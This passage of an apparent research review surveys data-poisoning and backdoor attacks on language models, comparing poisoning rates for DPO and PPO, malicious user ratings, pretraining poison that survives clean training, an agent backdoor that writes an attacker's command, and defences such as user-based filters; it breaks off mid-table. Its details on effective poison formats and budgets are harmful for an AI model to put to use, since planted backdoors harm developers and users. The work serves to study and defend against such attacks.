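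A less ambitious attack may need less poisoned data. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) made a chatbot trained with RLHF mention a chosen entity in a positive or negative light by adding poisoned preference pairs equal to 1% to 5% of the original dataset. They point out that developers often use the same preference dataset for both supervised fine-tuning and the reward model, which gives the attacker access to both stages.

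### Is DPO easier to poison than PPO?

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, report that an attack on DPO can succeed by poisoning 0.5% of the data, while an attack on PPO needs at least 4%. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models of about 7 billion parameters on the same Anthropic comparisons.

The 4% figure comes from Rando and Tramèr, who chose the pairs at random. The 0.5% figure assumes an attacker who trains a clean DPO model and then poisons the pairs it separates most strongly, which requires access to the base model and the dataset. The table shows how much the trigger increased the harmfulness of replies after five epochs, as scored by a clean reward model. Each cell gives the result for randomly chosen pairs, then for the most strongly separated pairs.

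| Poisoning rate | Llama 2 | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.08 / 2.46 | 0.14 / 1.62 | −0.12 / 2.49 |
| 1% | 0.36 / 2.95 | 0.58 / 4.57 | 1.80 / 5.00 |
| 4% | 3.02 / 5.55 | 3.01 / 6.22 | 5.25 / 5.98 |

With random pairs, DPO needed about as much poisoned data as PPO, as Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge. Selecting which pairs to poison reduced the amount needed. The 0.5% figure fits Llama 2 best, while Mistral and Gemma needed about 1% of selected pairs to match or nearly match the effect of 4% of random ones.

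Selection may help because many ordinary pairs contain no clearly harmful response, so flipping them teaches the model little. This is probably not the whole explanation, because selection did not help against Rando and Tramèr's reward model. Its accuracy fell to 49.1% when they flipped the 0.5% of pairs with the largest difference in harmfulness, but to 42.5% when they flipped random pairs. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that training in two stages protects PPO from efficient attacks of this kind.

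The best pairs to poison also depend on the model. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either. An attacker who does not know which base model the developer will use would lose much of the advantage of choosing the best pairs.

More training epochs strengthened the backdoor, and so did a lower β, which lets the chatbot move further from the reference model. Attacks without a trigger were far less efficient. Even when attackers selected which pairs to poison, they had to poison 25% of the data to match the effect of poisoning 50% at random.

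Pathmanathan and colleagues ran PPO themselves only once, with 10% of the pairs poisoned at random, and got results similar to DPO's. But 10% is well above what an attack on either method needs, so this run could not show which one can be compromised with less poisoned data.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a better-matched comparison, applying DPO and PPO to the same starting models with the same preference pairs and randomly chosen poison. On the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, flipping 2% of the pairs led to an ASR of 100% after DPO, while flipping 5% of the reward model's training pairs had no meaningful effect on the chatbot after PPO. This is much stronger evidence that DPO is easier to poison, though it comes from one small model.

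| | Rando and Tramèr | Pathmanathan and colleagues | Sanderson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | PPO | DPO, with one PPO run | DPO and PPO |
| Base models | Llama 2 | Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma | Llama 3, Qwen3 |
| Comparisons | Anthropic, harmlessness | the same | the same |
| Measure of harm | clean reward model | clean reward model, GPT-4 ratings | harmful replies counted by hand |
| Random poison needed | 5% | about 4% to 5% for DPO | 2% for DPO, over 5% for PPO |

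The first two experiments use the same data and have one base model in common, Llama 2 7B, and each measures harm with a clean reward model. But their reward scales, test prompts and training schedules differ, so their thresholds are not strictly comparable. Only Sanderson and colleagues compared thresholds while keeping the base model, data and measure the same.

Another of their experiments supports the idea that PPO resists poisoning because the chatbot rarely writes harmful replies. They poisoned 2% of the refusals in the supervised fine-tuning data, about 90 examples, as well as the reward model's data. Clean PPO removed the effect of the supervised poison, and the reward model poison had no effect alone, but together they produced a working backdoor. The supervised poison presumably made the chatbot give harmful replies to triggered requests often enough for the reward model to reinforce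 them.

This may also explain why Rando and Tramèr's attack worked at 5%, since they poisoned the supervised data too. Another difference is that Sanderson and colleagues started with models trained on 4,500 refusals, which would make unprompted harmful replies rarer.

For DPO, Sanderson and colleagues compared poisoning 1.5% of the preference data with a split attack that poisoned 0.5% of the supervised data and 1% of the preference data. The split attack reached a high ASR with less training. They describe the two budgets as equal, but the 0.5% is a share of only the 4,500 refusals, or about 22 examples. In the preference data, 0.5% would be about 212 examples if they used all 42,500 comparisons. The split attack therefore also needed fewer poisoned examples.

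Theory gives a different ranking in some cases. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther et al., 2025) derives bounds on how many preference pairs an attacker must add to produce a chosen behaviour. Its results suggest that when this behaviour is far from the reference model's, DPO tends to stay closer to the reference model than RLHF does.

Their analysis assumes that RLHF finds the best policy for the learned reward, which removes the sampling problem that seems to protect PPO in practice. Their version of DPO also penalizes distance from the reference parameters, which may account for part of its resistance. The result is a useful warning that DPO need not always be weaker, but it provides little evidence about PPO runs that stop after one pass over the prompts.

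### Model size in PoisonBench

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) compared 22 models trained with DPO. In the first attack, 3% of the preference pairs taught the model to mention a chosen brand or political subject when the trigger was present. In the second, 5% of the pairs taught it to give worse answers, such as less helpful or less truthful ones. The table gives the average success of each attack for the model series that come in several sizes, in order of size. Success is measured by the increase in mentions, in percentage points, for the first attack and by the drop in a reward model's score for the second.

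| Series | Billions of parameters | Mentions | Worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 8, 29, 16, 31, 78, 54 | 16, 23, 27, 28, 31, 33 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 4, 14 | 37, 82 | 24, 29 |
| Llama 2 | 7, 13 | 67, 12 | 20, 24 |
| OLMo | 1, 7 | 10, 15 | 13, 17 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9 | 11, 9 | 20, 25 |
| Yi 1.5 | 6, 9 | 2, 1 | 24, 27 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that size does not reliably protect a model and that its effect varies by series. This fits the first attack well, but in the second, the larger model did worse every time in all six series, a trend much like the one Bowen and colleagues found in supervised fine-tuning. The measure may exaggerate this trend, because a larger model probably writes better answers before the attack and so its score has further to fall.

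Rankings based on the first attack are fragile because its results depend heavily on the brand and the trigger. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, mentions rose by 4 points for one brand and by 95 for another. The trigger mattered as much. For one of the brands, the standard trigger (a common phrase) raised mentions by 6 points on Llama 3 8B and by 65 on Qwen 1.5 14B. A phrase that fitted the conversation less well raised them by 94 and 99.5 points, which narrowed the gap between the two models from 59 points to 5.5.

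Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate ρ and found that the logarithm of the frequency *f* of mentions rose in a straight line. For one brand on Llama 3 8B, they fitted

$$\log f = 143.37\,\rho - 7.41$$

The formula predicts that a tiny amount of poison has only a small effect. Raising the poisoning rate from zero to 0.1% multiplies the frequency by only 1.15, while raising it by a full percentage point multiplies it by about 4.2. This contradicts their inference that even a tiny amount can change a model's behaviour dramatically. The relation must also fail at higher rates, since the line fitted for a political figure on the same model predicts mentions in 189% of replies at a poisoning rate of 3%.

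A final test compared DPO with four other methods that train directly on preferences, using Llama 2 7B. Answer quality fell by an average of 30.0 points with DPO and 22.7 with IPO, a variant designed to reduce overfitting. It fell by between 27.6 and 28.6 points with the other three, including rDPO, which is designed to cope with mislabelled pairs. IPO also showed a larger change in behaviour when the trigger was absent, so it did not contain the attack better in every respect. The test did not include PPO.

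### Ratings from ordinary chatbot users

If the developer trains on users' ratings, an attacker can poison the preference data without being hired as an annotator. Users can only approve or disapprove of text that the chatbot wrote, whereas in dialogue-based learning they supply text for it to imitate. This should limit attackers who use ratings to behaviour the chatbot already shows.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) shows a way around this limit. The attacker writes a prompt that makes the chatbot about equally likely to give the planted answer or the normal one, then upvotes the planted answer and downvotes the normal one.

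They simulated the provider's training on Zephyr-7B with 2,000 ratings, 200 of them malicious. They mainly used KTO, which is similar to DPO but learns from single responses marked good or bad. They tried to plant false financial news, an insecure coding habit and facts about an invented animal. General ability hardly changed on a short knowledge test.

| | Multiple-choice questions | Open questions |
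|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 5% → 51% or 65% | back to the normal answer |
| False financial news | 34% → 80.7% | back to the normal answer |
| Insecure code | up to 53% | 60% |

The two figures for the animal come from two wordings of the attacker's request. The higher figure comes from the wording that included the question other users would later ask.

For the two kinds of false claim, success on multiple-choice questions did not carry over to open-ended ones. The open-ended answers did not change even when 2,000 of the 5,000 ratings were malicious. In a preliminary run with 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000, the planted content appeared in 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a behavior the model already shows, such as writing insecure code, is easier than overriding facts it has learned.

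The measured effect of poisoning also depends on the test format. A multiple-choice test only compares the probabilities a model assigns to two answers, so the model can choose the planted answer even if it would almost never write it. Suppose training raises a planted sentence's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, while the true sentence it was paired with stays at one in ten million. The model's multiple-choice answer switches to the planted sentence, but its open-ended answers barely change.

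*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap for ordinary DPO poisoning. With 10% of the pairs poisoned, the models learned the planted preference, but their answers to new prompts only partly reflected it. Tests that compare the probabilities of two fixed responses may therefore overstate the danger to users.

The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share. For the financial news, 100 malicious ratings were enough for a statistically significant effect. When Hillel and colleagues mixed those 100 with 10,000 normal ratings, the model still chose the planted answer in 73% of multiple-choice questions. One person could easily submit 100 ratings, but a large provider collects far more than 10,000.

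DPO gave much weaker results than KTO on the same data for the invented animal. Hillel and colleagues call the two methods' effects comparable, but they report 11% for DPO on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. The attack works to some extent with both methods, but its strength seems to depend heavily on which one is used.

These results assume that the provider trains on users' ratings without screening them and keeps each rating attached to the attacker's oddly worded request. Commercial providers may have safeguards that the experiment did not include. The experiment also trained the chatbot directly on the ratings. A provider that first fitted a reward model to the ratings and then used PPO on its own prompts would probably be harder to attack, because PPO could reinforce the planted answer only if the chatbot first produced it without the attacker's help.

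## Poison planted in pretraining and followed through later training

Planting text on the web poisons a chatbot much earlier in training than flipping preference labels does, but the attacker doesn't control the fine-tuning and preference training that follow. Developers can check the data for those later stages far more carefully than a web crawl, so a pretraining attack works only if its effect survives clean training. Re-alignment left most of the split-trigger backdoors in TinyLlama and Vicuna, but those were planted during fine-tuning, when both models could already chat.

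### Four kinds of poison after clean fine-tuning and DPO

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained five decoder-only models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, on 100 billion tokens each. Poison made up 0.1% of the text, or about 100 million tokens. They then trained the models only on clean data, using supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless conversations, followed by DPO on the same two collections.

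The poisoned documents looked like chat transcripts in the formats of five existing chat models. None of these matched the format of the finished chatbot, which an outside attacker would not know. Zhang and colleagues tested four attack goals, each on separate models.

| Goal | Trigger | Result after fine-tuning and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Write gibberish | yes | gibberish in up to 100% of replies |
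| Repeat the user's prompt | yes | larger models leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Answer harmful requests | yes | no consistent rise in unsafe replies |
| Favour one product or a false fact | no | consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if the finished chatbot differs measurably from an unpoisoned one. Attacks aimed at three of the four goals met this low standard. The researchers could not measure the effects of most attacks before fine-tuning, because a base model does not yet hold conversations. The experiment therefore shows that some poisoning survives fine-tuning, but not how much its effects weaken.

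The gibberish backdoor was the most robust. It persisted at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, or a million tokens, and without the trigger the poisoned models wrote as coherently as clean ones. The evidence for the planted preferences is weaker because the test compared the probabilities of two prepared answers. That method can overstate the effect on open-ended answers, as it did with the malicious user ratings.

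The backdoor for harmful requests did change the models, whose replies to triggered requests often broke down into incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models, trained on only about 5% of the usual data, were not capable enough to learn the full pattern.

The order of training may be another reason. As *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* points out, continuing a harmful request with harmful text is normal behaviour for a model in pretraining. The poison therefore did little to link compliance to the trigger, and when safety training later taught the models to refuse, they had no learned exception for the trigger to retain. TinyLlama and Vicuna had learned to refuse and to make the exception at the same time.

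### When clean training removes a backdoor

Clean data removes a backdoor much faster when it trains directly against the backdoor's target behaviour. The paper that reported the near-constant finding tested this on the Pythia model that switched from English to German after a trigger. Fine-tuning on 2,000 questions in German with answers in English reduced the ASR almost to zero. More pretraining on clean text weakened the backdoor only slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each tenfold increase in steps weakened it by about the same amount.

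A developer who does not know what the backdoor does cannot choose data this well. Backdoors that unlock harmful answers are an exception, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests anyway. This may be why clean preference training worked so well against the backdoor in Sanderson and colleagues' study, which had entered during supervised fine-tuning. Clean DPO and clean PPO each brought the backdoor's attack success rate close to zero in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and in Llama 3 8B.

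That result seems to conflict with the re-alignment of TinyLlama and Vicuna, which also used refusals. One difference is the number of poisoned examples. Sanderson and colleagues tested clean DPO against about 22 and clean PPO against about 90, while each re-aligned model had learned from 2,000 poisoned conversations. The training methods also differ, since DPO starts with the same loss on every pair, even for a model that already behaves well.

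Clean DPO does not always work this well. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned adversarial behaviour from poisoned reasoning examples and then went through DPO on 10,000 examples of correct and incorrect mathematical reasoning. The attack's success rate fell but stayed above 50%, and the model's benchmark scores fell too.

The best-known work on persistence is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), which fine-tuned backdoors into models from Anthropic's Claude family. According to the summary in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning removed them most effectively, especially from smaller models. Zhang and colleagues note that the backdoors came from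 large amounts of malicious data after pretraining, so the results show how well an existing backdoor resists removal, but not whether poisoned web pages could create one.

### A backdoor that appears after fine-tuning

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed poison through a longer sequence of clean training. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then turned each model into a command-line agent, a program that carries out a user's requests by writing commands for a computer to run. The backdoor was meant to make the agent write a command the attacker had chosen.

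Three clean stages followed pretraining:

- supervised fine-tuning of all the weights on about 144,000 examples, nearly half of them command-line tasks and the rest general or safety data
- DPO on 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe replies
- reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks, in which the model tried each task several times and a program checked the results

Hu and colleagues drew 32 responses to each of about 1,000 test prompts. Their main measure, Pass@32, is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 32 responses contained the attacker's command. Pass@1 is the share of all responses that contained it. If one response to prompt *i* contains the command with probability *p*ᵢ, the expected value for *k* responses to each of *n* prompts is

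$$\text{Pass@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-(1-p_i)^k\right)$$

A backdoor that rarely works on any single attempt can still have a high Pass@32. If every prompt has a 2% chance of producing the command, Pass@1 is 2% but Pass@32 is 48%. If instead 2% of prompts always produce the command and the others never do, both measures are 2%. Most attack success rates in earlier sections come from a single response to each test input, so Pass@1 is the fairer figure to compare with them.

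The table gives Pass@32 followed by Pass@1, both as percentages, for the most effective version of the attack. Each figure is the mean of three training runs.

| After | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8.0 / 0.3 | 2.9 / 0.1 | 30.2 / 3.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.2 / 0.7 | 55.9 / 14.1 | 92.0 / 48.7 |
| DPO | 15.4 / 0.8 | 56.0 / 13.6 | 91.3 / 48.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 13.1 / 0.7 | 51.9 / 10.9 | 92.7 / 50.9 |

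Attack success was usually low after pretraining, rose sharply with supervised fine-tuning in the two larger models, and hardly changed after that. Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to the model learning the chat format. A base model cannot yet answer requests in that format, so it seldom writes any command, including the attacker's. Clean fine-tuning teaches it to respond with commands, and what it learned from the poison then affects which command it writes.

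The 30.2% for the largest model after pretraining is an average of three runs that varied widely. One run was at 85.0%, while the other two were at 1.3% and about 4%. Some base models can evidently show the backdoor without fine-tuning, though it is unclear why this one did. A developer who tested only one of the other two base models could easily have concluded that the poison had failed.

The results after DPO are weak evidence that backdoors resist preference training. DPO ran for only about 220 updates, compared with about 11,000 during supervised fine-tuning, and its peak learning rate was 40 times lower. Its data also concerned safe conversation rather than commands. Sanderson and colleagues removed a backdoor with preference data that directly addressed the backdoor's target behaviour.

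The reinforcement learning stage is a better test because it greatly improved the agents' accuracy on clean tasks but left the largest model's backdoor intact. However, the training tasks contained no trigger, so the agent would almost never write the attacker's command, and training had almost no chance to penalise it.

### Larger models kept more of the backdoor

After all the training, Pass@32 rose with model size from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%, and Pass@1 rose from 0.7% to 10.9% to 50.9%. This comparison isolates the effect of model size better than most in earlier sections, because the models share a design, a tokeniser, a corpus and a training schedule. However, results varied widely between runs, with Pass@32 ranging from 0.5% to 30.6% for the smallest model, from 24.4% to 83.5% for the middle one and from 87.9% to 96.7% for the largest. The two smaller models' ranges overlap, but the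 largest model's range is entirely above both.

Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models retain a rare association better through later training. Their measurements do not rule out that larger models instead learn the association better during pretraining. The low scores after pretraining may reflect the unfamiliar chat format, so they do not show how much each base model had learned. Testing the base models on plain-text documents that mention the trigger would help to distinguish the two explanations.

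Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite trend for a planted preference. They trained five models from scratch on data that included text comparing one brand favourably with a competitor. The attack had no trigger. The table shows, for a poisoning rate of 0.1%, how many percentage points more often the poisoned models preferred the attacker's brand than clean models did.

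| Parameters | Before fine-tuning | After clean fine-tuning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Because the amount of training text grew with model size, the largest model trained on 20 times as much poison as the smallest, but it kept a smaller share of the effect. Each score is based on 20 test questions for each of three pairs of brands, so the difference between the two largest models means little, though the decline from the smallest models to the largest is clearer.

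The planted preference may have behaved differently from the command backdoor because it has no trigger. It affects answers to ordinary questions, which clean fine-tuning also changes, but clean fine-tuning includes no examples with the trigger that would correct a backdoor. If larger models learn more from both poisoned and clean data, they could keep more of a backdoor that depends on a trigger and less of a general preference.

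The change in test format may also account for some of the loss. Graf and colleagues tested each base model in the format of its poisoned data and each fine-tuned model in a chat format. A preference tied to the original format could look weaker in chat even if fine-tuning had not removed it.

Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more prone to repeat their prompts, but saw no clear size trend for the other three attack goals. The larger models had little chance to show an advantage because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, about 166 per parameter for the smallest and 14 for the largest. The smallest averaged 47% on general benchmarks and the largest only 51%.

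The effects of pretraining data do not always fade during later training, even without a trigger. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which does not study an attack, reports that models pretrained on positive writing about AI remained better aligned than a baseline after identical fine-tuning and DPO. This later training was much more extensive than in the experiments above, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs.

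### Stating a rule or imitating a conversation

Hu and colleagues wrote the poison in two ways. One version imitated conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the agent answered with the attacker's command. The other stated the link between trigger and command in prose, in the style of a technical document.

They also used two kinds of trigger. The rare-string trigger never occurs in normal text, so an attacker has to place it where the agent will read it. The ordinary-string trigger is harmless-looking text that can occur naturally on the victim's computer. The table gives Pass@32 and then Pass@1, as percentages, after reinforcement learning.

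| Trigger and poison | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string, stated rule | 13.1 / 0.7 | 51.9 / 10.9 | 92.7 / 50.9 |
| Ordinary string, conversations | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.0 | 3.2 / 0.1 |
| Rare string, stated rule | 2.1 / 0.1 | 4.0 / 0.4 | 10.5 / 1.8 |
| Rare string, conversations | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Documents that stated the rule were far more effective than conversations, even though the conversations looked more like the agent's eventual work. Hu and colleagues suggest that conversations teach a pattern of response, which clean chats can overwrite, while documents teach something closer to a belief. Clean training can show the agent how to use commands without contradicting that belief.

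The results fit this account but do not establish it. The conversation poison already scored close to zero after pretraining, so clean training may have had little to overwrite. The models may have tied the behaviour to the 32 chat formats in the poison, none of which matched the agent's. The documents also came in 50 styles and the conversations in only 20, and the greater variety could have helped the model generalise.

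Poison written as conversations can survive later training when its target is simpler, as when Zhang and colleagues taught their models to write gibberish. Poison written as prose does not always last longer. When Graf and colleagues removed the speaker labels from their brand comparisons, the effect disappeared after fine-tuning in the largest model (−0.3 points), while the effect of the two labelled versions remained a little over 2 points. However, the unlabelled text still consisted of questions and answers rather than a stated rule.

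The gap between 92.7% and 10.5% partly reflects the test prompts. The ordinary string appeared in requests to set up software, where a command like the attacker's would fit. The rare string appeared in a note attached to an unrelated task, so to run the command the agent had to abandon or add to the user's request. Putting both triggers into the same requests would have given a fairer comparison.

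The ordinary-string trigger worked almost as well on strings that had not appeared in the poison as on strings that had. After supervised fine-tuning, its success rates at 4 billion parameters were 92.0% and 92.2% respectively. Clean models never wrote the command in response to either trigger.

Hu and colleagues also checked whether the poisoned models produced the command without the trigger. At most 0.06% of responses contained it on the rare-string tasks, and none did on a separate set of ordinary command-line tasks. They report no such check for the set-up requests, so the poisoned models may have learned to respond partly to requests of this kind, not only to the string.

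### How much poison the attack needed

The attack used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the corpus. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, mostly with the rare-string trigger and a single training run each. The table shows Pass@32 after reinforcement learning for models trained on poison that states the rule.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
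| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 1.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 20.8% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.6% |

With 2,500 documents, the attack on the largest model succeeded on about 14 of 1,000 prompts, and Pass@1 was 0.07%. The command never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real, though very small.

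These runs also complicate the size trend. With 50,000 documents, the 1.7-billion-parameter model was far more vulnerable than the 4-billion-parameter one. The smaller model had trained on less than half as much clean text, which may have helped the attack, but with only one run at each size, the difference could also be due to chance. The earlier finding that a near-constant number of documents is enough may not extend to this behaviour. In that earlier work, 250 documents were enough to make models produce gibberish, but the same number had no effect in Hu and colleagues' runs at any of the three model sizes.

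Graf and colleagues simulated poison in the comment sections of web pages and ran the pages through a public data-cleaning pipeline. About 72% of the comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived filtering, or about 4% overall. At that rate, an attacker would need more than 12 million comments to get 500,000 poisoned pages into a corpus, and about 63,000 to get 2,500 in. Other pipelines may filter more or less strictly.

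Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish poison and poison that teaches a model to repeat instructions, but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. Gibberish, the most persistent of Zhang and colleagues' four attack goals, may therefore be easier to stop before training than planted claims.

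### From command-line agents to chatbots

Chatbots are trained in the same order, first on plain text and then on a chat format, so a backdoor may stay hidden in the base model and appear only after instruction tuning. Much of Hu and colleagues' fine-tuning data consisted of general instructions and safe replies, like a chatbot's, and training on it did not remove the backdoor. The attacker did not need to know the chat format.

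The target behaviour is harder to transfer to conversation. The attacker's command was nearly the same string every time, so the model had to learn only one response. Hu and colleagues say they have not shown that responses the model adapts to the situation would last as well. The closest equivalent in conversation is a fixed sentence, which DialoGPT learned easily from poisoned dialogues. Varied insults would probably be harder to plant, as they were in BlenderBot.

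Clean training is also more likely to discourage toxic replies than unfamiliar commands. Safety data trains a chatbot to stay polite when a user is hostile, but little in the agents' clean data would have discouraged them from running a command during software set-up. Zhang and colleagues tried to unlock harmful answers and failed, which suggests that poison is less likely to last when later training discourages the target behaviour.

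The reinforcement learning results provide little evidence about chatbots, because the agents trained on single-turn tasks that a program could check, whereas a chatbot is more likely to train on a reward model's scores for whole conversations. None of the tests used a trigger spread over several turns, so it is also unknown whether such a trigger would survive the same sequence of training.

Pass@32 suits agents better than chatbots because an attacker with many attempts needs only one successful harmful command to compromise a computer. Pass@1 is more useful for chatbots because a toxic reply mostly affects the person who receives it. If a trigger came up once in each of 10,000 conversations, a Pass@1 of 50.9% would mean about 5,090 bad replies, and a Pass@1 of 0.7% would mean about 70.

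## Defences built for dialogue models

Later clean training does not reliably remove a backdoor, so developers also need ways to keep poison out of the data or to catch it in the finished chatbot. Toxicity filters let reworded abuse through, re-alignment leaves most split triggers working, and training a model less makes it perform worse. Some other defences use features specific to conversation. Whoever wrote a message has usually written others, and a reply should fit what came before it.

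### Scoring users as well as messages

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested filters that judge a message partly by what else its author has written. They divided users into helpers, who give honest feedback, and trolls, who try to mislead the system. They trained a 128-million-parameter safety classifier on users' labels of whether messages were safe. They reported the classifier's error rates, with safe and unsafe messages weighted equally. These rates do not measure how often a chatbot gives toxic replies.

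An example-based filter splits the data into several parts. For each part, it trains a model on the other parts, compares the model's predictions with the users' labels, and deletes the examples where they disagree. A user-based filter counts these disagreements for each user and deletes all examples from users with too many. A combined filter deletes those users' examples as well as individual suspicious examples from the remaining users.

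Suppose the model's predictions are right 80% of the time, and a troll mislabels 80% of messages, as in the main experiment. The model then disagrees with 20% of a helper's labels and 68% of a troll's (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). One disagreement is weak evidence that a user is a troll, but if each user labels ten messages, a filter that removes everyone with at least five disagreements will remove about 94% of trolls and 3% of helpers.

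A softer version scores each message using both kinds of evidence:

$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,g(\text{the same user's other messages})$$

*f* is the probability that the model gives to the user's label, and *g* is the average of *f* over the user's other messages. If *f* is 0.6 and α is 0.5, the message scores 0.4 when the user's other messages average 0.2, and 0.7 when they average 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 would remove the message only in the first case.

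The training sets had 200 messages from about 20 users. The table gives the classifier's error rate in per cent.

| Filter | Helpers only | 50% trolls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 31 |
| Example-based | 5 | 19 |
| User-based | 6 | 23 |
| User-based and example-based combined | 5 | 12 |
| Soft user score | 4 | 15 |
| Perfect knowledge of the trolls | 4 | 8 |

Filtering by user alone worked less well than filtering by example alone. Ju and colleagues explain that deleting all of a troll's data also discards the troll's honest labels, which are valuable in such a small training set. The combined filter did best because it could remove the worst users and also delete bad examples from the rest. It caught 83% of the troll examples, compared with 68% for the example-based filter, but almost half of what it deleted was good data.

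None of the filters helped against trolls who wrote only subtly unsafe messages and labelled them all as safe. The error rate was 21% without a filter and 28% with the combined filter. Ju and colleagues suggest that this is partly because no one in the training data labels such messages correctly, so the model has nothing to learn from. Dialogue-based learning has a similar weakness, because a chatbot that imitates its users treats every message as a good example.

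*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot that Meta released to the American public, partly to study learning from users. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the users' messages to be poor, and 42% of those (about 13% of all messages) to be rude or inappropriate. Users who wrote one unsafe message were more likely than others to write more. Ju and colleagues tested their soft user score on 527 of the users' messages, using an existing safety classifier. The soft user score identified poor messages better than scoring each message alone.

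BlenderBot 3 has an encoder-decoder version with 3 billion parameters and decoder-only versions with 30 and 175 billion. A user-based filter can serve all three because it works on the data before training. Its use depends on the training stage, however, because each example must be traceable to its author. Tracing is possible for conversations, user ratings and annotators' judgements, but rarely for text from the web.

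When Shuster and colleagues released BlenderBot 3, they planned to filter its training data by user but had not yet done so. Its successor, BlenderBot 3x, was trained on public conversations, with techniques meant to learn from helpful users and ignore hostile ones. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) report that people preferred BlenderBot 3x to BlenderBot 3 and that it gave safer replies in difficult situations. This comparison is encouraging, but it does not show how much the filtering contributed.

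The trolls in these experiments varied in their habits, and some wrote deliberately difficult messages, but none adapted to the filter. User scores become less reliable when each account writes few messages. In the example above, if each account wrote two messages, a filter that requires two disagreements would catch only 46% of the trolls and would still remove 4% of helpers.

### Checking whether the reply fits the message

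A defence can also work after training, by checking messages as they arrive. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation* proposes making a small change to a message, such as deleting one word, and comparing the model's replies to the two versions. If the deleted word was the trigger, the reply should change from malicious to normal.

In translation, it is enough to compare the outputs for a sentence and a slightly changed version of it, since the two translations should barely differ. The same comparison causes false alarms in dialogue, because a chatbot can give different acceptable answers to nearly identical questions. For example, it might answer "What's your name?" with "David" and "What is your name?" with "John".

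A backward model, which predicts the message from the reply, avoids this because both "David" and "John" suggest that someone asked for a name. For a message *x* with reply *y*, and a changed message *x*′ with reply *y*′, the suspicion score is

$$\text{Score}(x) = \frac{1}{|x|}\,\big|\log p(x \mid y) - \log p(x' \mid y')\big|$$

where |*x*| is the length of the message. Bayes' rule shows why a fixed malicious reply stands out:

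$$\log p(x \mid y) - \log p(x) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y)$$

A good reply is more likely after this message than after a random one, so the right-hand side is positive and the reply makes the message easier to guess. A fixed reply unrelated to the message doesn't make the message easier to guess, and in clean data it may even be less likely after this message than elsewhere, so the right-hand side is zero or negative.

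For example, a seven-word message about a flat tyre might contain one trigger word, and the backward model might give the message a probability of 10⁻¹² after the malicious reply. Without the trigger, the chatbot asks about a repair kit, and the backward model gives the shortened message a probability of 10⁻⁵. The difference in logarithms is 16.1, so the score is 2.3. If deleting an ordinary word changes the reply from a question about a repair kit to directions to a bike shop, the probability might change only from 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, for a score of 0.23.

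The experiments used small encoder-decoder transformers trained on German translations of English talks and on film subtitles. Each cell gives the percentage of poisoned inputs caught, then the percentage of clean inputs wrongly flagged. ONION, the fluency check from the translation experiments, uses only the input.

| Attack | Translation, backward | Translation, ONION | Dialogue, backward | Dialogue, ONION |
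|---|---|---|---|---|
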